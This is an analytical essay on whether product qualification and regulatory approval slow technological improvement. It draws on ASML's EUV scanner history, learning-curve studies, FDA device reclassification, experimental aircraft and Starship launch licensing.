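Small losses multiply over hundreds of steps. If a chip needs 500 steps and each leaves 99.9 percent of chips undamaged, about 61 percent work at the end. If a new machine ruins 5 percent of chips at one step, the share falls to 58 percent, and engineers have to find out which of the 500 steps caused the drop. By the time they notice, every wafer started in the past few months may have the same fault.

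Intel responds to this problem with a method called "Copy Exactly". It develops a process in one factory, and its other factories copy everything that might affect the result, including the models of machine and their settings. An engineer who wants to change something must first show that the change helps, and Intel then makes it at every factory that runs the process. The method is similar to the NRC's rules on reactor changes, but Intel imposes it on itself and could drop it at any time. It also makes copying a process easier than improving one, because a new factory can start with a process that already works.

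Safety assessment adds little to the wait. SEMI S2, a guideline from the industry association SEMI, covers hazards to workers such as toxic gases, high voltage, lasers and fire, but not whether the machine makes good chips. Chipmakers often require an S2 assessment in their purchase contracts, though it isn't a state licence. An assessor can examine a new model while its maker is still testing it, and identical machines can rely on the same report.

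Governments control some exports of chip-making tools. ASML needs a licence to ship even some of its older types of scanner outside the EU. These controls affect which customers can buy a machine, but not how long they take to qualify it.

### Two decades of EUV machines

The table draws mainly on ASML and WikiChip, a reference site about chips. The EXE models belong to a newer platform called High-NA.

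| Machine | First shipment | Rated wafers per hour | First volume use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha demo tool | 2006 | – | Research only |
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 10 | Development only |
| NXE:3300B | 2013 | 50, after an upgrade | Development only |
| NXE:3350B | 2015 | – | Development only |
| NXE:3400B | 2017 | 125 | 2019, at TSMC |
| NXE:3400C | 2019 | 170 | Joined existing EUV production |
| NXE:3600D | 2021 | 160 | Joined existing EUV production |
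| NXE:3800E | By early 2024 | 220 | Joined existing EUV production |
| EXE:5000 | 2023 | About 110 | Mainly research |
| EXE:5200B | 2025 | 175, or 135 in recent tests | 2026, at Intel (High-NA platform) |

The speed ratings are for different doses of light. WikiChip gives doses of 10 millijoules per square centimetre for the NXE:3100 and 20 for the NXE:3400B, while ASML rates its newer NXE models at 30. The NXE:3600D looks slower than the NXE:3400C only because its rating is for a higher dose.

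Most of the nine years before 2019 went into making the machines fast enough, not into qualifying them. EUV became affordable for mass production only when the light source reached 250 watts, which allowed 125 wafers an hour. CDRinfo's *ASML 3400B Production Platform For EUVL Ready For Shipping* (2017) reported the first shipment of a scanner rated at that speed in March 2017. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC started volume production with EUV in the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019). Its South Korean rival Samsung had launched an EUV process in October 2018, according to bit-tech.

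The qualification lag was therefore about one and a half to two years, after much practice on earlier machines. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that more than a million EUV wafers had been processed by 2017 and another 900,000 in 2018.

### High-NA at four chipmakers

The finest line a scanner can print is about *k*₁*λ*/NA wide, where *λ* is the wavelength, *k*₁ depends on the optics and the process, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather. ASML's High-NA platform raises the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which narrows the finest line from 13 nanometres to 8. Tom's Hardware estimates that a single exposure can then fit about 2.9 times as many transistors into the same area.

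ASML shipped the first High-NA scanner, an EXE:5000, to Intel in December 2023, and shipped the first production model, an EXE:5200B, in April 2025. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced on 15 July 2026 that Intel was using High-NA in volume production. That was two years and seven months after the first delivery, and about 15 months after the first production model shipped.

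Intel had planned to start using High-NA scanners with its 14A chips in 2027. It started sooner, using them for certain layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors made with an existing process, 18A. Intel qualified those layers for both High-NA and the older EUV scanners, with matching yields (the share of chips that work), so it can return to the older scanners if a High-NA machine fails. This reduced the risk, but it also means that these processors do not depend on the new machine.

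Other chipmakers are moving more slowly. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) counts ten machines running at four customers on 1 September, with three more on the way. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, installed an EXE:5200B High-NA scanner in 2025 to prepare for future mass production. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and SK hynix assemble industry-first 'commercial' High-NA EUV system* explains that the company can use the scanner to test new layouts and materials long before it commits to High-NA. Samsung aims to use High-NA for a logic process that should enter production around 2030.

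TSMC also plans volume use from 2030, according to ASML (2026). It already had a research model by July 2025 (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*), so its wait will last at least four and a half years. Intel has shown that the platform can make products for sale, which suggests that TSMC's longer wait is mostly a commercial choice. In July 2026 TSMC still considered High-NA too expensive (LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*). Huang also concluded that adoption now depends more on cost than on whether the optics work (2026, *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*).

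Part of the cost problem comes from the masks. With today's 6-inch masks, a High-NA scanner prints only half the usual area in one exposure, so a large chip must either fit in that area or be printed in two exposures. ASML and TSMC want a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and production with them by 2033. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the promised productivity gain at 40 percent. Mask makers and the suppliers of materials and handling equipment have to change their products first, so this gain will arrive about ten years after the first High-NA scanner did.

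### Upgrading machines already in place

Chipmakers can improve some scanners without replacing them. In 2025 ASML upgraded some NXE:3800E machines already in customers' factories to the full 220 wafers an hour. Upgrades can also bring the EXE:5000 closer to production performance. Service and upgrades made up 30 percent of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to ASML (2026), and the company is greatly expanding the upgrades it offers.

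An upgrade avoids most of the steps that slow down a new platform. The scanner is already in place, and if the upgrade doesn't change the optics, the masks and coatings can stay the same. Engineers still have to check that the faster machine prints the same patterns. ASML does not publish how long this check takes, but it should take far less than the 15 months that High-NA needed after its first production model shipped.

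### How much each generation gains

ASML's scanners improved fastest before anyone used them in volume production. Between 2010 and 2017, rated throughput rose from 10 to 125 wafers an hour, doubling every 1.9 years. From 2017 to 2025 it rose only to 220, a doubling time of 9.8 years. The newer rating is based on 50 percent more light per wafer, and correcting fully for that would shorten the doubling time to 5.7 years. The true figure is probably between the two, because a scanner also spends time moving and aligning wafers.

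The gain in speed from one model to the next has varied a lot. The NXE:3400C was about 35 percent faster than the NXE:3400B, according to ASML, and the NXE:3800E was 37 percent faster than the NXE:3600D. The EXE:5200B was 60 percent faster than the EXE:5000. ASML plans smaller gains for later High-NA models. TrendForce reports that the EXE:5200B processes 135 wafers an hour in one exposure mode, and that later models are planned to reach 160, 175 and, by the end of the decade, 180. Those are gains of 19, 9 and 3 percent. ASML's older figure of 175 wafers an hour for the EXE:5200B probably assumes a different mode.

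Throughput figures alone understate the value of High-NA scanners, which can print in one exposure what an older scanner prints in two or three. An NXE:3800E that exposes every wafer twice finishes 110 wafers an hour, so an EXE:5200B at 135 is 23 percent faster. If the older scanner needs three exposures, the new one is 84 percent faster. This difference helps explain why chipmakers disagree about when High-NA is worth buying.

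For chip buyers, computing per dollar is a better measure of progress. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates the cost of a transistor in successive generations of chip technology. Generation names such as 7nm are labels rather than measurements.

| Change of generation | Gain in transistors per dollar |
| --- | --- |
| 12nm to 7nm | 61 percent |
| 7nm to 5nm | 19 percent |
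| 5nm to 3nm | 4 percent |

At 4 percent per generation, the number of transistors per dollar would take about 18 generations to double, so faster qualification would help very little.

The gain is even smaller for AI. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a large chip from 12nm to 3nm without improving its architecture would make it run typical AI work at most 2.9 times as fast, because smaller transistors do not speed up access to memory. A 3nm wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12nm wafer, so performance per dollar of silicon rises by only 11 percent. From 7nm to 3nm, it falls by about 6 percent. These figures do not include the large savings in electricity.

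Computing per dollar has nevertheless grown quickly, doubling about every two and a half years in Epoch AI's data on graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, it would have risen 4.6-fold in the five and a half years between the first 12nm and 3nm chips. Cheaper transistors account for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of 2.3 for everything else, such as better architecture, simpler number formats and packaging that places fast memory beside the processor. For AI work, the silicon itself may account for as little as a factor of 1.1.

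These estimates cover different periods and can't separate architecture from packaging, but they suggest that more than half of the progress came from changes that don't need a new scanner. In simulations in *Defying Moore*, a specialised 12nm design outperformed Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, which use 7nm and 5nm technology. ASML's newest machine for advanced packaging, the XT:260, uses 365-nanometre light, an old technology.

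### Frequent releases from slow programmes

High-NA took almost ten years to reach its full specification, but ASML still released a new NXE model about every two years because the programmes overlapped. While one group of engineers worked on High-NA, others brought out four new NXE models. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists the NXE:3800E, its successor the NXE:3800F, the High-NA scanners and upgrades for older machines among the projects that ASML paid for in 2025.

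ASML doesn't wait for production results from one model before it designs the next, either. It shipped the first NXE:3400C in the third quarter of 2019, just after TSMC had begun volume production with EUV. ASML still expects to learn from Intel's use of High-NA machines how to set them up and keep them running more of the time, but it can apply much of that knowledge to existing machines.

Chipmakers overlap their work in the same way. Designing a chip and getting the first samples running typically takes about 18 months, according to *Defying Moore*, and many teams can design chips for the same process at once. TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, entered volume production about a year after N7, the process it improved on, and fitted 15 to 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Each generation of airliners improves fuel efficiency by a similar percentage, but the generations are 16 years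 apart.

But counting releases can exaggerate progress. TSMC planned to start volume production of another process, N6, by the end of 2020. N6 was 18 percent denser than N7, so it was hardly denser than N7+. Its main attraction was that customers could reuse their N7 designs. TSMC brought out two improved processes in under two years, but together they delivered only about one generation's gain in density.

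### Do better chips make better scanners?

Chips play a more direct part in making their successors than airliners or reactors do. Light bends and spreads as it passes through a scanner, so the pattern on a mask must differ from the pattern the chipmaker wants on the wafer. Engineers work out the difference by simulating the optics and the chemistry of the wafer's coating, which takes a lot of computing. Better chips can run these simulations faster, and the resulting masks help make better chips.

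But older chips can do the same calculations. If a new processor offers twice as much computing per dollar, a company without it can get the same computing by spending twice as much on old ones. A delay to the new processor then raises the cost of designing the next mask or scanner, but the work can go ahead. Better methods also reduce the need for new processors. ASML uses machine learning to make its simulations more accurate while cutting the computing time they need.

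The scanners do not depend on their latest predecessors either. About 95 percent of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The company estimates that its PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, produces around two thirds of the components in devices such as the latest smartphones. Older types of scanner print most of the layers even on the most advanced chips.

Chipmakers can therefore expand while they wait for a better machine. ASML can make around 65 NXE scanners in 2026 and plans 30 percent more capacity for 2027. If it kept up that growth, its annual output would double every 2.6 years, much faster than the throughput of each machine does.

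Older chips can handle the simulation needed to develop a new scanner today, and manufacturers can make enough of them. Scanner development would depend on the newest chips if either of these changed. A long qualification lag for one scanner mostly delays the finest features on the most advanced chips, and designers can improve those chips in other ways in the meantime.

### What AI engineers could speed up

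Abundant AI labour would help most with the work between tests. It could write scanner settings, sort defect images and choose which experiment to run next. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral AI, partly in the hope of bringing products to market faster.

Waiting for test results limits certification more than the number of test wafers does. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault affects fewer than one wafer in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 wafers in a row without it. One scanner can expose that many in about 22 hours at 135 wafers an hour. But the electrical results arrive only after the wafers have gone through the rest of the factory, which can take months.

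Suppose qualification takes two years because engineers need four rounds of changes, each lasting six months. ASML's new inspection machine uses 25 electron beams to find some defects up to a month and a half before the final electrical test would. That could cut the total to 18 months. If AI engineers also chose better experiments and needed only two rounds, the total would fall to nine months. Testing many changes at once on different wafers could save more time, but one round would still take four and a half months.

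Better simulation could avoid some rounds of qualification, but it exists largely to catch problems that engineers don't yet know how to model, such as contamination from a new material or a part that drifts out of alignment after weeks of use. Ageing tests on finished chips would still take time.

Robots might shorten other parts of the wait. Assembly at the customer's site takes six months, and a larger workforce working around the clock could probably do it faster. At Intel, about eight months passed between the first shipment of an EXE:5200B and the end of acceptance testing, so faster installation could have saved as much time as faster process development.

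### A delay without a regulator

Suppose AI could design and build a new scanner instantly, but engineers needed results from volume production before they could design the next one. If each model were 37 percent faster than the last and qualification took between 15 months and two years, throughput would double every 2.8 to 4.4 years. Today's scanners do not follow such a strict sequence, since ASML's programmes overlap. Abolishing a licensing authority would not change the doubling time, because the example does not involve one.

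Dropping SEMI S2 assessments would make the machines more dangerous for workers, and chipmakers would not learn any sooner whether the chips work. Chipmakers could skip some of their own tests, but they already have a strong incentive to do so when it is profitable, since an idle scanner costs them hundreds of millions of dollars. Moving to a country with looser rules would not help, because a chipmaker would still have to wait for its wafers.

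## Comparisons between technologies with different approval burdens

MRI scanners have improved about 14 times as fast as milling machines, although a new scanner needs clearance from the FDA and the design of a new milling machine usually needs no state approval. If approval were the main limit on how fast machines improve, scanners should improve more slowly. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists yearly improvement rates for 28 technologies, which earlier research calculated from long records of performance. The table shows seven of them.

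| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time | Outside approval of a new design in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRI scanners | 47.5% | 1.5 years | FDA clearance |
| CT scanners | 36.7% | 1.9 years | FDA clearance |
| Photolithography | 24.0% | 2.9 years | None, but chipmakers qualify the machines |
| Aircraft | 12.2% | 5.7 years | Type certificate |
| Solar panels | 9.5% | 7.3 years | Electrical safety certification |
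| Milling machines | 3.4% | 20 years | Usually only electrical certification |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 years | Usually only electrical certification |

These rates depend heavily on what researchers measure. The fuel efficiency of new jets has improved by 1 percent a year since 1970, while the rate given for aircraft is about 12 times that. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that approval explains why some technologies improve faster than others.

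Shorter cycles seem to go with faster improvement. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) studied the same 28 technologies and measured the average age of the patents that each field's patents cite. It ranged from about 7 to 18 years, and fields that built on newer inventions improved faster (the correlation between age and improvement rate was −0.59). The age of cited patents is only a rough proxy for the length of the generation cycle, and causation could run the other way, since fast progress makes old inventions obsolete sooner.

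*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses the position of each field's patents in the citation network to estimate yearly improvement rates for 1,757 technologies. The estimates range from 1.9 percent for mechanical removal of hair and wrinkles to 229 percent for a kind of network software. Most of the fastest fields are software, which developers can change and release without manufacturing anything.

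### What a learning rate measures

Comparisons of energy technologies mostly use the learning rate, which is the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount ever installed doubles. How fast cost falls per year therefore also depends on how quickly that total doubles. With a learning rate of 20 percent, cost falls by about 11 percent a year if the total doubles every two years, but by only about 2 percent a year if it doubles every ten. For a learning rate *r* and a doubling time *T*, cost falls at a continuous rate of −ln(1 − *r*)/*T*.

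A learning rate can therefore fail to reflect the effect of certification. If slow approvals doubled *T*, the technology would improve half as fast each year, but its learning rate would be the same.

It is also hard to tell whether costs fall because of production or simply with time. MIT News describes a test on 62 industries in which Wright's law, based on cumulative production, predicted progress best, and Moore's law, based on time, came second. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that the two perform similarly because they give similar forecasts when production grows smoothly. The Second World War offers a better test because military output changed abruptly. According to Singh and colleagues, later research on that period attributes about half of the fall in the cost of military products to production experience and half to a trend over time.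 If that split held elsewhere, a delay that held back production would slow only about half of the improvement.

### Small machines learn faster

Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, collected published learning rates for 41 technologies, from household appliances to power stations. The average was 16 percent. The learning rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size, so a 10-kilowatt machine would have a learning rate 7.5 points higher than a 1,000-megawatt power station. If a technology grows from one megawatt to a million, a learning rate of 11 percent leaves its final cost about four times as high as a rate of 17 percent would.

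Size accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in learning rates. Sweerts and colleagues warn that the original studies used different methods and covered technologies at different stages of maturity.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, found a somewhat stronger relationship, with size accounting for 33 percent of the variation. Because a bigger power station can be cheaper per megawatt even if nobody has learned anything, they also removed the effect of economies of scale and counted units instead of capacity. Size still accounted for 33 percent. The correction does matter for individual technologies, since *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* attributes a substantial part of the cost decline in several of them to scale, not learning.

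Nuclear power's costs rose as the industry built more, but so did the costs of two technologies that need nothing like the NRC's design review. Nuclear power is therefore weaker evidence against regulation than it first appears. Flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from the exhaust of power stations, had a negative learning rate in the data of Wilson and colleagues. Pumped hydroelectric storage had the lowest rate in the data of Sweerts and colleagues, at −2 percent. Both technologies involve large installations that builders have to adapt to each site.

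### Complexity, size and regulation come together

Complexity can slow improvement even without a regulator. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled a machine as a set of parts, each of which affects *d* parts, including itself. In the model, engineers pick a part at random and try a change that alters the cost of every part it affects. They keep the change only if the total cost of those parts falls. The more parts a change affects, the less likely it is to lower their total cost.

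In the long run, cost in this model is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(*γd*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part and *d* is the number of parts each part affects, including itself. If *γ* and *d* are both 1, cost halves whenever the number of attempts doubles. If *d* is 3 instead, each doubling lowers cost by only about 20 percent, a typical figure for real industries. When some parts have more connections than others, the slowest-improving part eventually limits how fast the whole machine improves.

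Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between a technology's parts slow its improvement. They took about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 technologies and counted six words, such as "prevent" and "failure", that often signal one part interfering with another. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. Aircraft patents had the highest count, CT scanner patents the lowest and MRI scanner patents the third lowest. Both kinds of scanner may therefore have improved faster than aircraft because engineers can improve the scanners' parts more independently, although counting words is a crude way to measure that.

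Complexity also makes approval more burdensome, because a change that affects many parts needs more evidence as well as more redesign. Larger machines usually have more parts, cost more and last longer. In the data of Wilson and colleagues, unit cost accounts for 77 percent of the variation in part count and 80 percent of the variation in lifetime. Large machines can also do more damage when they fail, which is one reason governments regulate them more strictly.

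None of these studies measures approval time, and adding it might not separate its effect from those of unit size and market growth. If a review costs nearly as much for a small reactor as for a large one, regulation gives companies a reason to build large ones. Controlling for size would then hide part of the effect of regulation. Market growth poses the same problem, because slow approvals can hold back sales, as can weak demand.

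### Medical devices moved to lighter review

Comparing the same kind of product before and after its rules change is more informative. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) does this for American medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence, and approval costs its maker $75 million. A Class II device, such as an MRI scanner, usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the process costs $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Class I generally requires only registration. The cost and delay figures are averages from a survey of 204 mostly young companies.

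Rogers studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and compared them with similar devices whose class stayed the same and with devices that changed class later. Patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by at least 140 percent relative to every comparison group, from about eight patents and one submission a year for each type. The new patents received two to three times as many citations. Submissions jumped immediately, which suggests that companies already had products waiting, while patents rose gradually, as expected from new research.

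Moving from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect. Patent filings rose by 62 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison.

Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly after the move to Class II, and they fell after the move to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall partly to liability, since a company that no longer needs FDA clearance loses a defence against lawsuits and so has more reason to make its product safe. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler doubts the safety data because the FDA's accident database began to include new kinds of report between 1991 and 1996, around the time of many of the moves to Class I. Fiedler also doubts that the results for the 12 types apply to other Class III devices, because the devices the FDA moved had very different profiles from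 the rest.

This is the best evidence here that approval can hold back design work. It doesn't isolate the effect of delay, since the lighter class also reduced costs and the need for clinical trials. A doubling of patents also doesn't mean that performance improves twice as fast, because some of the new products may be competitors within the same generation.

### Light aircraft and their instruments

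Americans who build their own aircraft fly them on experimental certificates and can install electronic instruments that the FAA has not approved for factory-built aircraft. Dynon Avionics, a company near Seattle, sold its EFIS-D10A flight display to these builders for about a decade before the FAA allowed it in some factory-built Cessnas and Pipers in 2016. The company began selling its SkyView HDX display to builders in 2016, and the FAA allowed it in some factory-built aircraft about two years later, in 2018.

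The wait for FAA approval delayed the benefits for owners of certified aircraft, but Dynon kept improving its products. It launched the original SkyView in 2009, years before the FAA approved the older display for use in certified aircraft. Homebuilders gave the company income and operating experience in the meantime. If an unregulated market is large enough to pay for the work, a company can keep developing new generations of a product while earlier ones await approval for the regulated market.

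The comparison is less encouraging for whole aircraft. Since 2004, makers of light-sport aircraft have declared compliance with standards written by industry committees instead of getting type certificates. This led to many new models, but most use engines from the Rotax 912 family, which dates from 1989. A small market gives an engine maker little reason to design a new engine. The rules also limited these aircraft to two seats and, in most cases, 1,320 pounds, which prevented many improvements.

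In July 2025 the FAA adopted a reform that replaces the weight limit with a limit on stall speed and allows up to four seats. Manufacturers could certify new aircraft under it only from July 2026, so it is too early to see any effect on the pace of improvement.

### Starship's launch licences

SpaceX needs a licence even to test its giant rocket, Starship, so a late approval delays learning as well as sales. The licence covers risks to the public and the environment but does not certify the design. The table compares the dates when SpaceX or its chief executive, Elon Musk, declared the rocket ready with the licence dates.

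| Flight | Declared ready | Licence | Wait | Launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 September 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 71 days | 18 November 2023 |
| 4 | For launch on 6 June 2024 | 4 June 2024 | None | 6 June 2024 |
| 5 | 8 August 2024 | 12 October 2024 | 65 days | 13 October 2024 |
| 6 | – | 12 October 2024, with Flight 5 | None | 19 November 2024 |

The term "ready" is imprecise. After the licence for Flight 2 arrived, SpaceX put off the launch by a day to replace a part that moves the rocket's steering fins (Texas Public Radio, 2023). By 2 June, SpaceX had set a target of 6 June for Flight 4 (Pearlman, 2024), and the licence came on 4 June (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX Gets Starship Launch License, Targets June 6 Flight*, 2024).

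SpaceX and the FAA quarrelled publicly over Flight 5. According to The Space Review, SpaceX complained on 10 September that the rocket had been ready since the first week of August but the FAA did not expect to decide until late November. In a later post reproduced by NASASpaceflight (2024), the company said the FAA lacked the resources to review licences on time and spent what it had on unrelated matters.

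The FAA replied, in a statement quoted by Scientific American, that SpaceX could already have repeated Flight 4 under the existing licence. But the company had changed both the rocket and the mission, which for the first time included catching the returning booster with the launch tower. In mid-August it also sent new information showing that the flight would affect a larger area, so the FAA had to consult other agencies. SpaceX had therefore declared the rocket ready about a week before the FAA had all the information it needed, and the wait from mid-August was about eight weeks.

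Flight 5 came 129 days after Flight 4, and SpaceX could have flown it in about half that time without the 65-day wait. But some of the wait was useful. Digital Trends (2024) reported that the company planned more tests of the catching system and the next rocket in the meantime, and NASASpaceflight described tower upgrades that should make a catch more likely. The tower caught the booster on the first attempt.

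The FAA's October approval covered several flights like Flight 5 and the changes SpaceX wanted for Flight 6, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Approves Starship IFT-5 Test Flight Tomorrow*. Flight 6 took off only 37 days after Flight 5. As with the FDA's change control plans, a company can avoid a second wait if it can describe its next improvement early enough. Otherwise, the FAA licence allows only flights that match the application and its approved amendments. For each amendment, the agency must also check whether its earlier environmental assessment still holds, as the FAA's *Written Re-Evaluation of the 2022 PEA for Starship/Super Heavy* (2024) explains.

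### Military aircraft

Fighter jets need no civil type certificate, but they can take longer to develop than airliners. The US Air Force chose Lockheed's design for the F-22 in 1991 and declared the aircraft ready for combat in December 2005, more than 14 years later. The F-35 took almost as long, from a contract in 2001 to its first operational squadron in 2015. Boeing's 787, a completely new airliner, took a little over seven years from launch to certification.

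These fighter programmes still had to go through qualification, because the armed forces do their own safety approvals and operational tests. The fighters also combined stealth, new engines and much new software, and their budgets and requirements changed during development. But military projects can be much faster. Lockheed's F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, took five years from its contract in 1978 to service in 1983. It borrowed engines, flight controls and other parts from existing aircraft, and the Air Force ordered only a few dozen. Development times vary this much even among aircraft with no civil certification, so a long development time is weak evidence of a slow regulator.

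### Faults caught and faults missed

Certification can save time by catching a fault before a machine enters service. Airliner structures must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In February 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke in a ground test at 1.45 times that load. Airbus strengthened the wing, and the aircraft received its type certificate that December. Wiring problems delayed deliveries beyond that date, so the wing repair probably did not make airlines wait any longer.

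The 737 MAX shows the harm a missed fault can do. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, and after two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020. If another six months of review had exposed the fault, airlines would have gained 14 months of use. The longer review might still have missed it, because Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

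Nobody knows in advance which design has such a fault, so a longer review delays every design. Leaving aside the lives at stake, adding six months to every review saves time overall only if it prevents a 20-month grounding for more than 30 percent of designs. That is unlikely because long groundings are rare.

The extra six months need to prevent fewer failures to be worthwhile if a failure also delays the next generation. If a failure that costs *F* years occurs in a fraction *q* of generations, the average cycle becomes *L* + *D* + *qF*. If the authority takes three years longer over the next design, on top of the grounding, *F* is about 4.7 years. The extra six months are then worthwhile if they prevent a failure in more than 11 percent of generations. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 had a delay of this kind when Congress tightened the rules after the crashes.

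Starship's first flight, in April 2023, had a similar effect. The engines blasted a crater under the launch pad, and the rocket spun out of control before it exploded. Musk declared the next rocket ready on 5 September. Three days later, the FAA closed the accident investigation with a list of 63 corrections for SpaceX to make. The company had also installed a steel plate that sprays water during launch to protect the pad, which required more environmental review. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX poised for ‘mid-November’ launch of second Starship test flight* reported that the US Fish and Wildlife Service was still studying the water system after the FAA had finished its safety review. Flight 2 took off 212 days after Flight 1.
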